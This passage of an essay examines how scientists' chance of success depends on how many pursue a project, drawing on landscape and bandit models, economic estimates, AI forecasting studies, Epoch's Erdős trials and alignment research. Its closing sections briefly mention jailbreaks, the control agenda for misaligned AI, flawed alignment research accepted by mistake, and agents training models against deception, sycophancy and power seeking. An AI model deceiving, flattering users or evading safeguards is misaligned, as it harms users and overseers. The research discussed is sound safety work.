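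- Followers look at the eight squares around them and move to a visited one that is higher than their own. If none of the visited squares is higher, they try an unvisited one, and if there are none left they stop. If no square nearby has been visited, they pick one at random.
- Mavericks move to an unvisited neighboring square as long as their last move didn't take them downhill. If there are no unvisited squares nearby, they move to a higher one or stop. After a downhill move they step back and turn in a random direction.

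Mavericks did far better than controls or followers. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 of 100 runs, after 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95 runs but took 6,075 rounds on average, and ten followers never found both. Even 200 followers found both only 12% of the time, because they tended to follow one another's trails in circles.

Weisberg and Muldoon also measured "epistemic progress", the share of the worthwhile squares that somebody had visited. After 200 rounds, ten mavericks had covered 10% of them, 100 had covered 55%, 200 had covered 75%, and 400 had covered 90%. The first ten mavericks added an average of one percentage point each, while the last 200 added less than a tenth of a point each. For controls, progress rose linearly with their number.

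Progress in this sense is not a chance of success, but the comparison matters for the credit models, where the modeler has to specify the success function. Here the simulation produces the relation between the number of scientists and their results. On the same two hills, mavericks have diminishing returns and controls have constant returns. If real research is anything like this, a project's success function depends on how people search. Two communities with equally many scientists on the same project could then have different chances of success, and a scientist who wanted to know the success function would need to know how her colleagues work.

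Although a community of only mavericks performed best, Weisberg and Muldoon recommend a mixture of mavericks and followers. They reason that mavericks need more resources, since followers can borrow techniques and equipment from their neighbors. The simulation doesn't account for resources, so the recommendation rests on an assumption from outside the model.

### Corrections to the landscape model

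Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the original program didn't match the published rules. Under those rules, controls should cross the plain in nearly straight lines. In the program they stood still 98% of the time, which made them a poor standard of comparison.

Alexander and colleagues tried two simpler kinds of search. In one, scientists walk in a straight line forever and ignore the height of the land. Because the edges of the grid are joined, almost any such line will eventually cross every square. In the other, scientists wander at random on the plain and climb once they reach a hill. The table gives the results for ten scientists, with average times for the runs that found both peaks.

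| Search rule | Runs that found both peaks | Average number of rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls, as programmed | 95% | 6,075 |
| Straight line | 99.8% | 1,855 |
| Random walk | 98.9% | 249 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 |
| Followers | 0% | none |

Mavericks are about 76 times as fast as the controls but only about three times as fast as the random walkers, which have the one advantage of being able to tell which way is uphill. The error may also explain why the controls' returns looked constant, because searchers who hardly move seldom cover the same ground.

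The claim that mavericks help followers has held up less well. Weisberg and Muldoon found that adding ten mavericks raised epistemic progress from 7% to 15% with 100 followers, and from 17% to 28% with 400. They inferred from the larger gain with 400 followers that mavericks were leading followers to better ground. But ten mavericks on their own covered 12% in the same number of rounds, more than either gain. Aydinonat and colleagues report that a closer analysis by Alexander and colleagues found that the mavericks did not stimulate the followers, and that the extra progress came from the mavericks alone.

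Even the measures of success are doubtful. Aydinonat and colleagues describe Pöyhönen's objection that a community could find both peaks by having everyone stand on them, which would be terrible coordination. Epistemic progress, another measure, counts a square near the bottom of a hill as much as the peak.

*The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma 2015) attributes the result that everyone should explore new approaches to implausible modeling choices. In the original model, a scientist can only move to an adjacent square, and so can never take up an approach very different from her current one. Thoma lets scientists move further. Her "explorers" look for new approaches and her "extractors" work near approaches that others have found, but both avoid repeating what someone has already done. A mixture of the two is then beneficial, provided that scientists are not too inflexible about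 changing topics or too ignorant of others' work. After correcting the programming error and adding a small penalty for exploration, Pöyhönen also found that a mixed community performed best.

These results depend on the landscape. According to Pöyhönen, diversity helps only when the landscape is rugged, with many peaks and valleys. Alexander and colleagues tried a more general family of landscapes, in which the value of one feature of an approach can depend on its other features. Learning from others helped on some of these and was harmful on others. Alexander and colleagues say we know very little about the shape of real landscapes. The difficulty with success functions therefore remains for anyone who wants to apply the model to a real field. They need to know the landscape, even though the scientists in the model no longer do.

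The scientists in the landscape model still know a lot about the approaches they try, because a single visit always reveals an approach's true value. A visit uses no resources and takes the same time everywhere. In the terms of the credit models, every approach's success function reaches its maximum with the first visitor, so a second visitor adds nothing and no approach can need a critical mass. The landscape model therefore leaves out how an approach's chance of success can depend on the number of scientists pursuing it, which is what made success functions hard to know.

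Weisberg and Muldoon's model also leaves out credit, which they mention as something to add later. Its mavericks avoid visited squares because they follow a rule, whatever reward they would get, whereas the scientists Weisberg and Muldoon compare them to avoid crowded projects because returns diminish. The model can suggest that a community needs mavericks, but it can't show whether the priority rule or any other reward would produce them.

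### Learning from trials

The philosopher Kevin Zollman models scientists who learn about two rival theories from experiments. He uses a bandit model, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing two machines with unknown odds has to play both to find out which is better, but every play on the worse machine costs money. As Pesonen describes Zollman's version, each scientist tests whichever theory she currently thinks is better and gets a positive or a null result. She then revises her beliefs using her own results and those of colleagues she is in contact with.

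The revision follows Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. As an invented example, suppose everyone knows that method I works on half of all molecules. Method II works on either 60% or 40% of them, and a chemist thinks the two possibilities equally likely. She tries method II on ten molecules and it works on six. This result is more likely if the true rate is 60%, by a factor of

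(0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴) / (0.4⁶ × 0.6⁴) = 2.25

Her odds that method II is better rise from 1:1 to 2.25:1, so her confidence rises from 50% to 69%. She will use method II again and update her odds in the same way after the next results.

Bad luck can end this process. Even if method II works 60% of the time, it will succeed on three or fewer molecules in about 5% of ten-molecule trials. Three successes out of ten divide the odds in its favor by about five, so anyone who sees this result and was less than 83% confident in method II beforehand will then prefer method I. If that includes every scientist, method II won't be tried again, and no new evidence can correct the mistake.

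Zollman found that a community is less likely to get stuck like this if each scientist sees the results of only a few others. The misleading result then doesn't reach everyone, and some people continue with the better method until they have enough evidence to persuade the rest. This is compatible with Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations, where seeing fewer colleagues made the division worse, because the agents there lacked information about which projects their colleagues had chosen rather than what those colleagues had found. A community could do well by publicizing scientists' choices of project quickly and their results more slowly.

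Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, whom Aydinonat and colleagues cite, found that limiting communication helps only when the two theories are almost equally good. Zollman originally used success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. If the chemist thought that method II's rate was either 0.501 or 0.499, six successes in ten would raise her confidence from 50% to only 50.2%. She would need about 370,000 trials to become 95% confident in the truth, compared with about 36 in the first example. But if she chose the worse method, she would lose only one success in every thousand trials. So when scientists can easily get stuck on the worse method, getting stuck may do little harm, unless the methods also differ in some other way.

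The scientists in Zollman's model don't know the success rates in advance, which improves on the assumption that they know the success function. But they do know that there are exactly two options and how to interpret every result. The success rates also stay the same however many people work on a method, so the model has no critical mass. The scientists learn how good a method is, but never have to estimate how much an additional worker would improve its prospects.

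These scientists also don't compete, since each is rewarded for her own positive results and a colleague's success doesn't reduce her reward. Suppose ten chemists were 60% confident in method II before it worked on only three molecules out of ten. They are now 23% confident in it, and expect it to succeed about 45% of the time. If each chemist is rewarded only for her own successes, all ten use method I and learn nothing more about method II. Adding Kitcher's prize to the example changes this outcome.

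Now suppose that each method either works or fails in each round, and that everyone using a method that works shares a prize. When all ten chemists use method I, each expects 5% of a prize, while the first to switch would expect 45%. They keep switching until five use each method. Sharing credit this way therefore keeps both methods producing evidence, even if every chemist sees every result.

However, it also prevents the chemists from ever settling on one method. If later trials convince everyone that method II works only 40% of the time, four of the ten will still use it, because more people share the prize for method I. This would be wasteful if the community needs only one reliable method, but reasonable if one method often works on molecules for which the other fails.

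This combination still isn't a replacement for the credit models, because the chemists know that the number of people on a method doesn't affect its success rate. A replacement would have to let them learn the success function while they compete for credit. To learn it, they would need to see similar projects succeed and fail with different numbers of people working on them. A chemist who runs ten trials alone can learn a lot about a method's success rate, but nothing about how well a group of twenty would do with it.

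## What has been measured about returns and forecasts

Most of the evidence about real success functions is indirect. Economists have estimated how a whole field's progress responds to research effort, and computer scientists have tested how well people and language models predict which idea will work. The repeated attempts AI systems made at the same unsolved mathematical problems in 2026 come close to a direct measurement of a success function.

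### Returns across a whole field

Many economists use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. A technology A, such as the efficiency of a chess program, improves at a rate that depends on the research input I:

growth rate of A = θA^(−β)I^λ

Here θ sets the overall pace and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra research input speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ = 1, doubling the input doubles the rate of progress, and if λ = 0.5, it raises the rate by 41%.

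The credit models need something like λ, because they concern people who work at the same time. Suppose that a project can succeed at all with chance p, and that n people then make progress toward success at a rate proportional to n^λ. The success function is

p(1 − e^(−kn^λ))

When λ = 1, this is Kitcher's exponential function. Returns diminish from the first person on if λ is 1 or less, but the function is S-shaped if λ is above 1.

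Method II again has a ceiling of 30% and a 26% chance of success when 40 chemists use it. If all 100 chemists use method I, each expects 0.6% of the prize. A chemist who switches to method II alone has an 11% chance of success if λ is 0.4, 1.5% if λ is 1, and 0.2% if λ is 1.5. She gains by switching only if λ is below about 1.25.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted versions of Jones's equation to several fields. The ranges in the first two rows are 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors, and the ranges in the other rows are the 90% intervals they report.

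| Field | Research input | Estimate of λ | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US productivity, 1948–2014 | Number of researchers | 1.33 | −0.3 to 2.9 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests of new versions per day | 0.39 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.7 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | Authors of papers | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.3 |
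| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.8 |

Only the Stockfish estimate is precise enough to be useful. It implies that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%, so returns diminish. But it measures the effect of adding computer tests, not people. Developers may also run more tests when progress looks promising, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this.

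For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues cannot rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Researcher numbers and productivity rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data separate λ from β about as well as three independent observations would. The last four estimates each rest on a single figure for a field's long-run progress, so they depend heavily on what the researchers assumed beforehand.

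Older studies point more clearly to diminishing returns. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, who pooled earlier estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input, which economists call "stepping on toes". A table of earlier work in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists exponents between 0.12 and 0.34 for US patents. On those figures, doubling research input produces only 9% to 27% more patents. Estimates for groups of rich countries run from 0.20 to 0.85.

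However, a change in the law can change the number of patents even if research stays the same. It is also hard to decide whose work counts as input. Erdil and colleagues quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and his coauthors, who wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed.

Cotton-Barratt offers US drug approvals as evidence for logarithmic returns, since approvals rose roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially. Companies may have used up the easy drugs or duplicated one another's work, and only duplication depends on how a community divides its people today. Cotton-Barratt also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. The first number grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields and with its square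 root in new ones, so the value of an extra person fell more slowly in new fields. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

Even a reliable estimate of λ for a field would not determine the shape of a single project's success function. Suppose that every project in a field needs ten people and that researchers always work in teams of that size. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of teams, so the field has constant returns, but someone who tried a neglected project alone would achieve nothing. Data on whole fields can therefore fail to reveal the kind of critical mass that would keep Kitcher's chemists on method I.

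### Papers, citations and the chance of success

Papers are easier to count than discoveries, but the number of papers can grow steadily while the chance of a discovery barely rises. If ten groups find the same structure and each publishes it, they produce ten papers but only one discovery. A group that fails may also publish what it learned.

Structural biology shows how large the difference can be. Like the chemists in Kitcher's example, its researchers compete to find molecular structures, often with X-ray crystallography, and deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, started with 35,538 projects that had each produced one structure. When they kept only the first structure for each group of similar proteins, 22,127 remained, so nearly four in ten projects had worked on a protein similar to one already in the archive.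 Some of these repeats improved on poor earlier structures, but the repeats did not add a new structure to the list.

Hill and Stein also estimate each project's "potential" from what scientists could have known before they started: the type of protein, the organism it comes from, the gene that codes for it and the number of earlier papers about it. They use a statistical procedure called LASSO to select, from more than 4,000 such variables, the ones that best predict how often other papers will cite the structure in its first three years. This gives a predicted citation percentile for each of 20,434 structures, and the predictions account for about 18% of the variation in the actual percentiles.

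Hill and Stein's "potential" is an estimate of how much credit a structure will bring if somebody solves it, whereas the "intrinsic potential" in Strevens's model is the chance that a project will succeed. The archive cannot be used to estimate that chance because it contains only solved structures and no record of failed attempts. Hill and Stein's potential is also a poor substitute for difficulty, since they found it uncorrelated with a protein's size, which they use as a measure of complexity.

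Structural biologists know something in advance about how hard a protein's structure will be to solve. Membrane proteins are nearly a quarter of all proteins but only 1.5% of the structures in the archive, because they are very hard to purify and crystallize. A biologist can therefore tell that an attempt on a membrane protein is less likely to succeed than an attempt on most others, but that is not enough to predict how much a second laboratory would improve the odds.

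The study still supports part of the credit models. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race for priority than structures at the 10th, an increase of 60%. In a survey experiment, researchers from several fields expected more competition when Hill and Stein described a project as having higher potential. Scientists can thus guess which projects will attract more competitors without counting their colleagues, which makes the distribution assumption somewhat more plausible.

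But the races also lowered quality. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse on technical measures. The relationship was weaker among federally funded groups that cared less about publishing first. Hill and Stein estimate that, at $120,000 per structure, scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that competitors had rushed. The credit models omit this cost of the priority rule because they treat each project as either a success or a failure.

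### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether experts can tell good ideas from bad ones before anyone runs the experiment. They collected pairs of machine-learning ideas that conference papers had compared, such as two methods for getting around a chatbot's safety training, and removed the results from the descriptions. The experts had to say which idea in each pair had won on more benchmarks, the field's standard tests.

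Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text, judged 45 of these pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%. Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raised accuracy to just 60%. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, far less than a scientist would spend choosing her own project.

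The experts agreed with the majority on their panel 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues point out is close to the agreement between reviewers at a leading machine-learning conference. But each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. The success function assumption requires scientists to be accurate and to agree, and on this test the experts did little better than chance at either.

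Language models did better after training. Wen and colleagues further trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it consult older papers. It then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, and in 29 of the 45 pairs the experts had judged. It was also right on 21 of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, though random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reached 77.1% with a much smaller model, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and tested on 869 of them. The training ideas came from the same years as the test ideas, so the main test was not strictly a forecast. They report that the model's skill also carried over to later papers from other areas and to Wen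 and colleagues' pairs.

These tests require only a ranking, and both draw on published results, so they probably leave out many ideas that failed badly. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) also tested predictions of effect size. Language models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks and carried them out. Five models then had to predict each program's new score from its old score, the proposed change and the code. The study dropped nineteen of the changes because of failed runs or unusable predictions.

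The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, was right about whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the outcomes. That share ranged from 94% in one task to 39% in another. The test may be easier than choosing among serious proposals, because Bansal and colleagues had asked that half the ideas make the score worse.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. When the score changed by 1 unit, Opus 5.5 had predicted a change of only 0.61 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete information will seem to underestimate changes by this measure. Perfectly calibrated predictions that accounted for 49% of the variation would have given a figure of 0.49. Someone choosing a project needs to know how large the change will be given the prediction. The reported figures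 imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so by this measure it slightly overestimated changes.

In one of their checks, two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, and the results were nearly the same for 58 of them. For small, well-specified ideas like these, a second worker would add almost nothing, because the first already shows what the idea is worth. Weisberg and Muldoon make the same assumption about every approach in their landscape model, but it is much less plausible for a project that takes years.

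*SciPredict* (2026) covers 405 experiments in the natural sciences. Experts predicted the outcome correctly about 20% of the time, and language models between 14% and 26% of the time. The experts were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and on 5% of those they considered impossible to predict, while the models could not distinguish predictable questions from unpredictable ones. A scientist might therefore know which of her estimates are good enough to act on, even if most of them are poor.

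### Many attempts at the same problem

Muldoon and Weisberg rejected the idea that a project's chance of success is a frequency, because scientists work on each project only once. An AI system can start the same problem from scratch many times, so researchers can count its successes.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, reports a test of five AI models on unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a catalog of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and important. Each model had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the argument. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none.

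Because Bloom fixed the list in advance and Epoch reported every failure, the results give an actual success rate. Announcements of AI discoveries usually leave out the failures. With only two successes in 68 problems, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.4% to 10%. Even that interval may be too narrow, because it treats the problems as unrelated. Seven of them concern the same kind of object (Sidon sets), so one new insight might solve several.

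Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra's attempts accidentally ran to about $550 because Epoch did not yet know the model's price. The extra spending let Astra solve a third conjecture, at a cost of $405, but Epoch left that solution out of the score. One attempt at each conjecture therefore produced two solutions by $300 and three by about $550.

Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. The costs of these solutions show how the chance of success rose with spending.

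| Spending per attempt | Problem 74: solved | Problem 126: solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| $100 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| $150 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| $200 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| $250 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| $300 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

These are small success functions, with dollars in place of people. The function for problem 74 rises almost in a straight line. The one for problem 126 stays at zero until $150 and then climbs quickly, as an S-shaped function would. Four attempts are too few to establish a shape, but a slow start would make sense, because Astra had to find the argument and also write it all out in Lean, which can be a huge job. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines of code in Lean.

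Astra also solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, bringing the total to five solved conjectures. Epoch ran it two to five times on each of 56 others, and it failed in all 172 attempts.

These results show that an average success rate can mislead when problems differ in difficulty. Astra attempted 61 conjectures at least twice each, making 192 attempts in total, of which 14 (7%) succeeded. If every attempt had the same 7% chance, about 13 conjectures would have been solved at least once. Only five were, and ten of the 14 successes came from problems 74 and 126. The comparison is rough because Epoch did not plan these attempts as an experiment and the budgets varied.

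The marginal return was also much lower than the average. Adamczewski and Bloom estimated the cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on a 3% success rate at $300 per attempt. Epoch spent about $20,000 on the original run and over $220,000 on all its attempts. The extra $200,000 or so raised the number of solutions from two to five, at about $67,000 per additional solution.

Repeated failure is weak evidence that a problem is out of reach. If Astra had a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Its attempts may also be more alike than those of separate mathematicians would be. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found only three distinct arguments among the six solutions to problem 74, and the two solutions to problem 1 were essentially the same. Copies of one model could also keep missing the same idea.

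Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 32 runs of GPT-5 with dozens of runs of other models on an earlier set of problems with known answers. It estimated that further repeats would leave more than 30% of the problems unsolved. Later models have since passed that ceiling, so it was a limit of the earlier models and not of the problems. Astra's result on the Erdős conjectures has also been passed. Astra solved 5 of the 68 in Epoch's attempts, but by October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

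A problem is solved at the first success, so these rates, like Kitcher's record of other molecules, are useful only for judging similar problems. An advantage of the AI record is that Epoch can repeat the attempts with different budgets. But the record describes one system at a time, and a better researcher has a different success function on the same problem.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much results depend on who chooses the experiments. On eight machine-learning tasks, human experts and AI models chose the experiments while the same AI assistant wrote the code and ran them, for up to 40 hours on a single processor. Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores 2.3 times as fast as the best expert on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. In the example of the hundred chemists, making every chemist 2.3 times as effective would raise k in the exponential success function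 from 0.02 to 0.046, and the best division would move from 67 and 33 to about 58 and 42. A success function estimated from one group's record could therefore give another group the wrong division of labor.

Jaffe and Sherburn also warn that more time is not equivalent to more equipment. A researcher with twice the time can use each result to plan the next experiment, while one with twice the processors can only run more experiments at once. Adding people differs from both because they can share ideas or divide up the work. Epoch's repeated attempts show the value of another independent try, whereas a chemist joining a group of twenty would work with the others rather than independently.

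## Could alignment researchers estimate success functions?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Like Kitcher's chemists, they have to choose among approaches that may or may not succeed. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Expert Survey* that newcomers and funders may follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches, crowding out less visible work that would achieve more. A credit model could help show whether this is happening, but someone would first have to estimate how each approach's chance of success depends on the effort put into it.

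### When is an alignment problem solved?

Kitcher's chemists recognize the right structure when they find it. Some alignment research comes close to this. A developer who wants a chatbot to refuse harmful requests can send it a thousand such requests and count the refusals. But Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* describes the field as work that keeps future AI systems from having large unintended effects on the world, and nobody can test a method on a system that doesn't exist yet.

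Mistakes may also go unnoticed. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to have AI agents do alignment research. If nobody finds a solution, the developers at least know that the plan has failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about research that looks compelling but contains critical errors, so that developers become confident in a system that isn't aligned. They expect such errors because alignment includes many fuzzy tasks whose results are hard for people to judge.

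Undetected errors would lower a project's maximum chance of success. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of producing a real solution and a 1% chance of producing a flawed one that everybody accepts, and that work stops at the first accepted solution. After 100 attempts, the community will have accepted a solution 87% of the time, but half of those solutions will be flawed, so its real chance of success is 43%. More attempts can't raise that chance above 50%. Chemists who made the same attempts but recognized every wrong answer would have a 63% chance after 100 attempts and would approach certainty with more. Anyone who estimated the success function from a record of accepted solutions would overestimate it by a factor of two.

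Kitcher also assumes that one successful method is enough. But alignment agendas often serve different purposes. In "control", one of the agendas Arb Research lists, researchers assume that an AI system is misaligned and look for ways to get useful work out of it safely. Evaluations for deception can reveal a problem without fixing it. Success at either would not make the other redundant.

*Orthodox Problems*, a page of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025, matches agendas to the problems they might solve, based on one view of what those problems are. It lists 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 under corrigibility, the property of allowing people to correct a system or shut it down. Two agendas for the same problem may be alternatives, like Kitcher's two methods. But if value specification and corrigibility both need solutions, solving one is worth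 little without solving the other.

This changes how a community should divide its people. In the example of the hundred chemists, with ceilings of 60% and 30% and k = 0.05, one success was enough and the best division was 57 and 43. When the community needs both projects, and they succeed or fail independently, its chance of success is the product

p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) × p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

The ceilings p₁ and p₂ now multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect which n is best. An even split is best unless the projects differ in responsiveness, and here it succeeds 15% of the time. If k is 0.05 for one project and 0.01 for the other, the best split puts 65 of the 100 people on the slower one.

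Credit can do more damage in this case. With k = 0.01 for both projects and the same ceilings as before, researchers who share a prize for success on their own project all stay on the one with the higher ceiling. This lowers the community's chance of success by less than one percentage point if either project would be enough, but makes success impossible if both are needed.

### Counting people and money

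Estimates of how many people work on alignment depend heavily on whom they include. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. The estimate comes from a list of organizations, and its author acknowledged in the comments that the list missed some. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 people work on just one agenda, iterative alignment, which adjusts a model's behavior by training it on better outputs. That guess includes the teams that do this work at most of the large AI companies, which probably explains why it is so close to the other estimate for the whole field.

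Researchers on small agendas are no easier to count. The *Weak-to-strong generalization* page of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025, gives a range of 2 to 20 full-time equivalents for work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. David Baek is listed both there and under *Pragmatic interpretability*, so a careful count would have to divide researchers' time between agendas.

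How much a tenfold range matters depends on what one wants to calculate. If k is 0.05 and the ceiling is known, one more person would add about 2.5 times as much to an agenda with 2 people as to one with 20. That error is tolerable for somebody who only wants to know which agendas are neglected. But if one tried to estimate k from experience, and an agenda with somewhere between 2 and 20 people had reached half of its ceiling, the estimate would be 0.35 for 2 people and 0.035 for 20, so the estimate of responsiveness would also have a tenfold range.

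Arb Research acknowledges that its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, and they think they mostly captured work on problems already clear enough to write papers about. A reader whose group appears in the review reported that three titles listed for the group did not exist, although the links were correct. The review also counts papers and posts for each agenda, including 44 for sparse coding, a technique for interpreting neural networks, and 4 for weak-to-strong generalization. A high count may mean only that an agenda is popular or easy to write about.

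Funding figures tend to cover whole programs. O'Brien and colleagues mention a call for proposals in which the funder Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas. That averages about $1.9 million per area, but readers can't tell from the total how much any one area would receive.

### Asking experts about tractability

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to asking researchers about marginal returns. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers to rate areas from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security, a field that includes alignment, and 53 did so. They encouraged people to rate only the areas they knew. To measure tractability, they asked how far respondents agreed, from 1 to 5, that another $10 million over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" in each area they rated.

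Only a few people rated each area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings for either importance or tractability. The area that ranked first overall, predicting which abilities emerge as models grow, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

The experts agreed much more about some areas than others. All 16 who rated the detection of hidden capabilities must have chosen 4 or 5 for tractability, because the average was 4.25 and the variance only 0.20. For AI architectures that allow formal proofs of safety, 12 experts gave tractability ratings with an average of 3.33 and a variance of 2.97, which is higher than the average variance of 2 expected if raters picked one of the five answers at random. The 95% interval for that average runs from 2.2 to 4.4, while the averages for all 76 remaining areas lie between 2.33 and 4.33, so the survey doesn't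 show whether this area is among the most tractable or the least.

Even unanimous ratings would not give a success function. "Significant, measurable advancements" could mean a solution or one good paper, and "agree" doesn't correspond to any probability. The experts also considered just one amount of money, so their answers cannot show how the benefit changes with effort.

A low tractability rating is therefore ambiguous. The experts gave access control, which limits who can reach a model and what they can do with it, 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Perhaps the highest achievable probability of success is low, or the area already has enough people. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that areas like this, most of which concern computer security, probably need larger programs lasting many years. In that case, the first $10 million would achieve little and the next $50 million might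 achieve a lot, as with an S-shaped function.

Future surveys could ask about several amounts, but the answers would have to be very precise. Suppose an expert says that a project would have an 8% chance of success with 10 people and a 13% chance with 20. If the function is exponential, these two answers determine it, with k = 0.047 and a ceiling of 21%. Few people would notice a difference of one percentage point in their own judgments, but changing the second answer to 14% would raise the estimated ceiling to 32%, and changing it to 12% would lower the ceiling to 16%.

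### Automated researchers on narrow problems

AI agents can make many attempts at the same alignment problem if a test can score them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this with ten failures of language models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests ("jailbreaks"), and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a way to train a small model, train it for about half an hour and receive a score.

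Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior, averaged over three to five benchmarks. They used a geometric mean, so a method that closed half of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

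Scores rose with time for all ten failures. The top-ranked methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen. For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The researchers spent up to eight hours on each of the 30 ideas they submitted. For each of the seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

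Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' best score for each failure also came from about 150 methods, whereas the best human score came from about four ideas. If human and automated proposals were equally good, one of the agents' would still come first about 97% of the time. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about what many attempts can achieve than about whether agents or humans have better ideas.

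It also makes headcounts a poor measure of effort. Chen and colleagues say an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the hardware that trains the models. The humans earned $150 an hour, so eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200.

The records of these runs could yield something like a success function. One could choose a target, such as the best human score, and calculate the share of runs that reached it within two hours, four hours and so on. That would show how the chance of success rises with time for a team of five. Learning what additional researchers contribute would require repeating the runs with teams of different sizes.

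Chen and colleagues did observe how agents divide their work. On jailbreaks, they gave teams of five agents five different human ideas to start from. These teams began with more varied proposals than teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, the proposals were about as varied as if 92% came from one family of techniques and 8% from another. The agents could all see one leaderboard and received no extra reward for trying something different, so they converged on similar methods, much as Kitcher's high-minded chemists did.

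Crowding does not seem to have hurt the agents' results much. The teams with five starting ideas scored no better than the others. Agents working on jailbreaks switched from one kind of training to another when the second began to score higher, which is easy to do when a test takes half an hour. Still, the agents may have overlooked some good methods. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model judged to be novel, the winning method for power seeking did much better in a separate behavioral test, though the winning method for sycophancy did worse.

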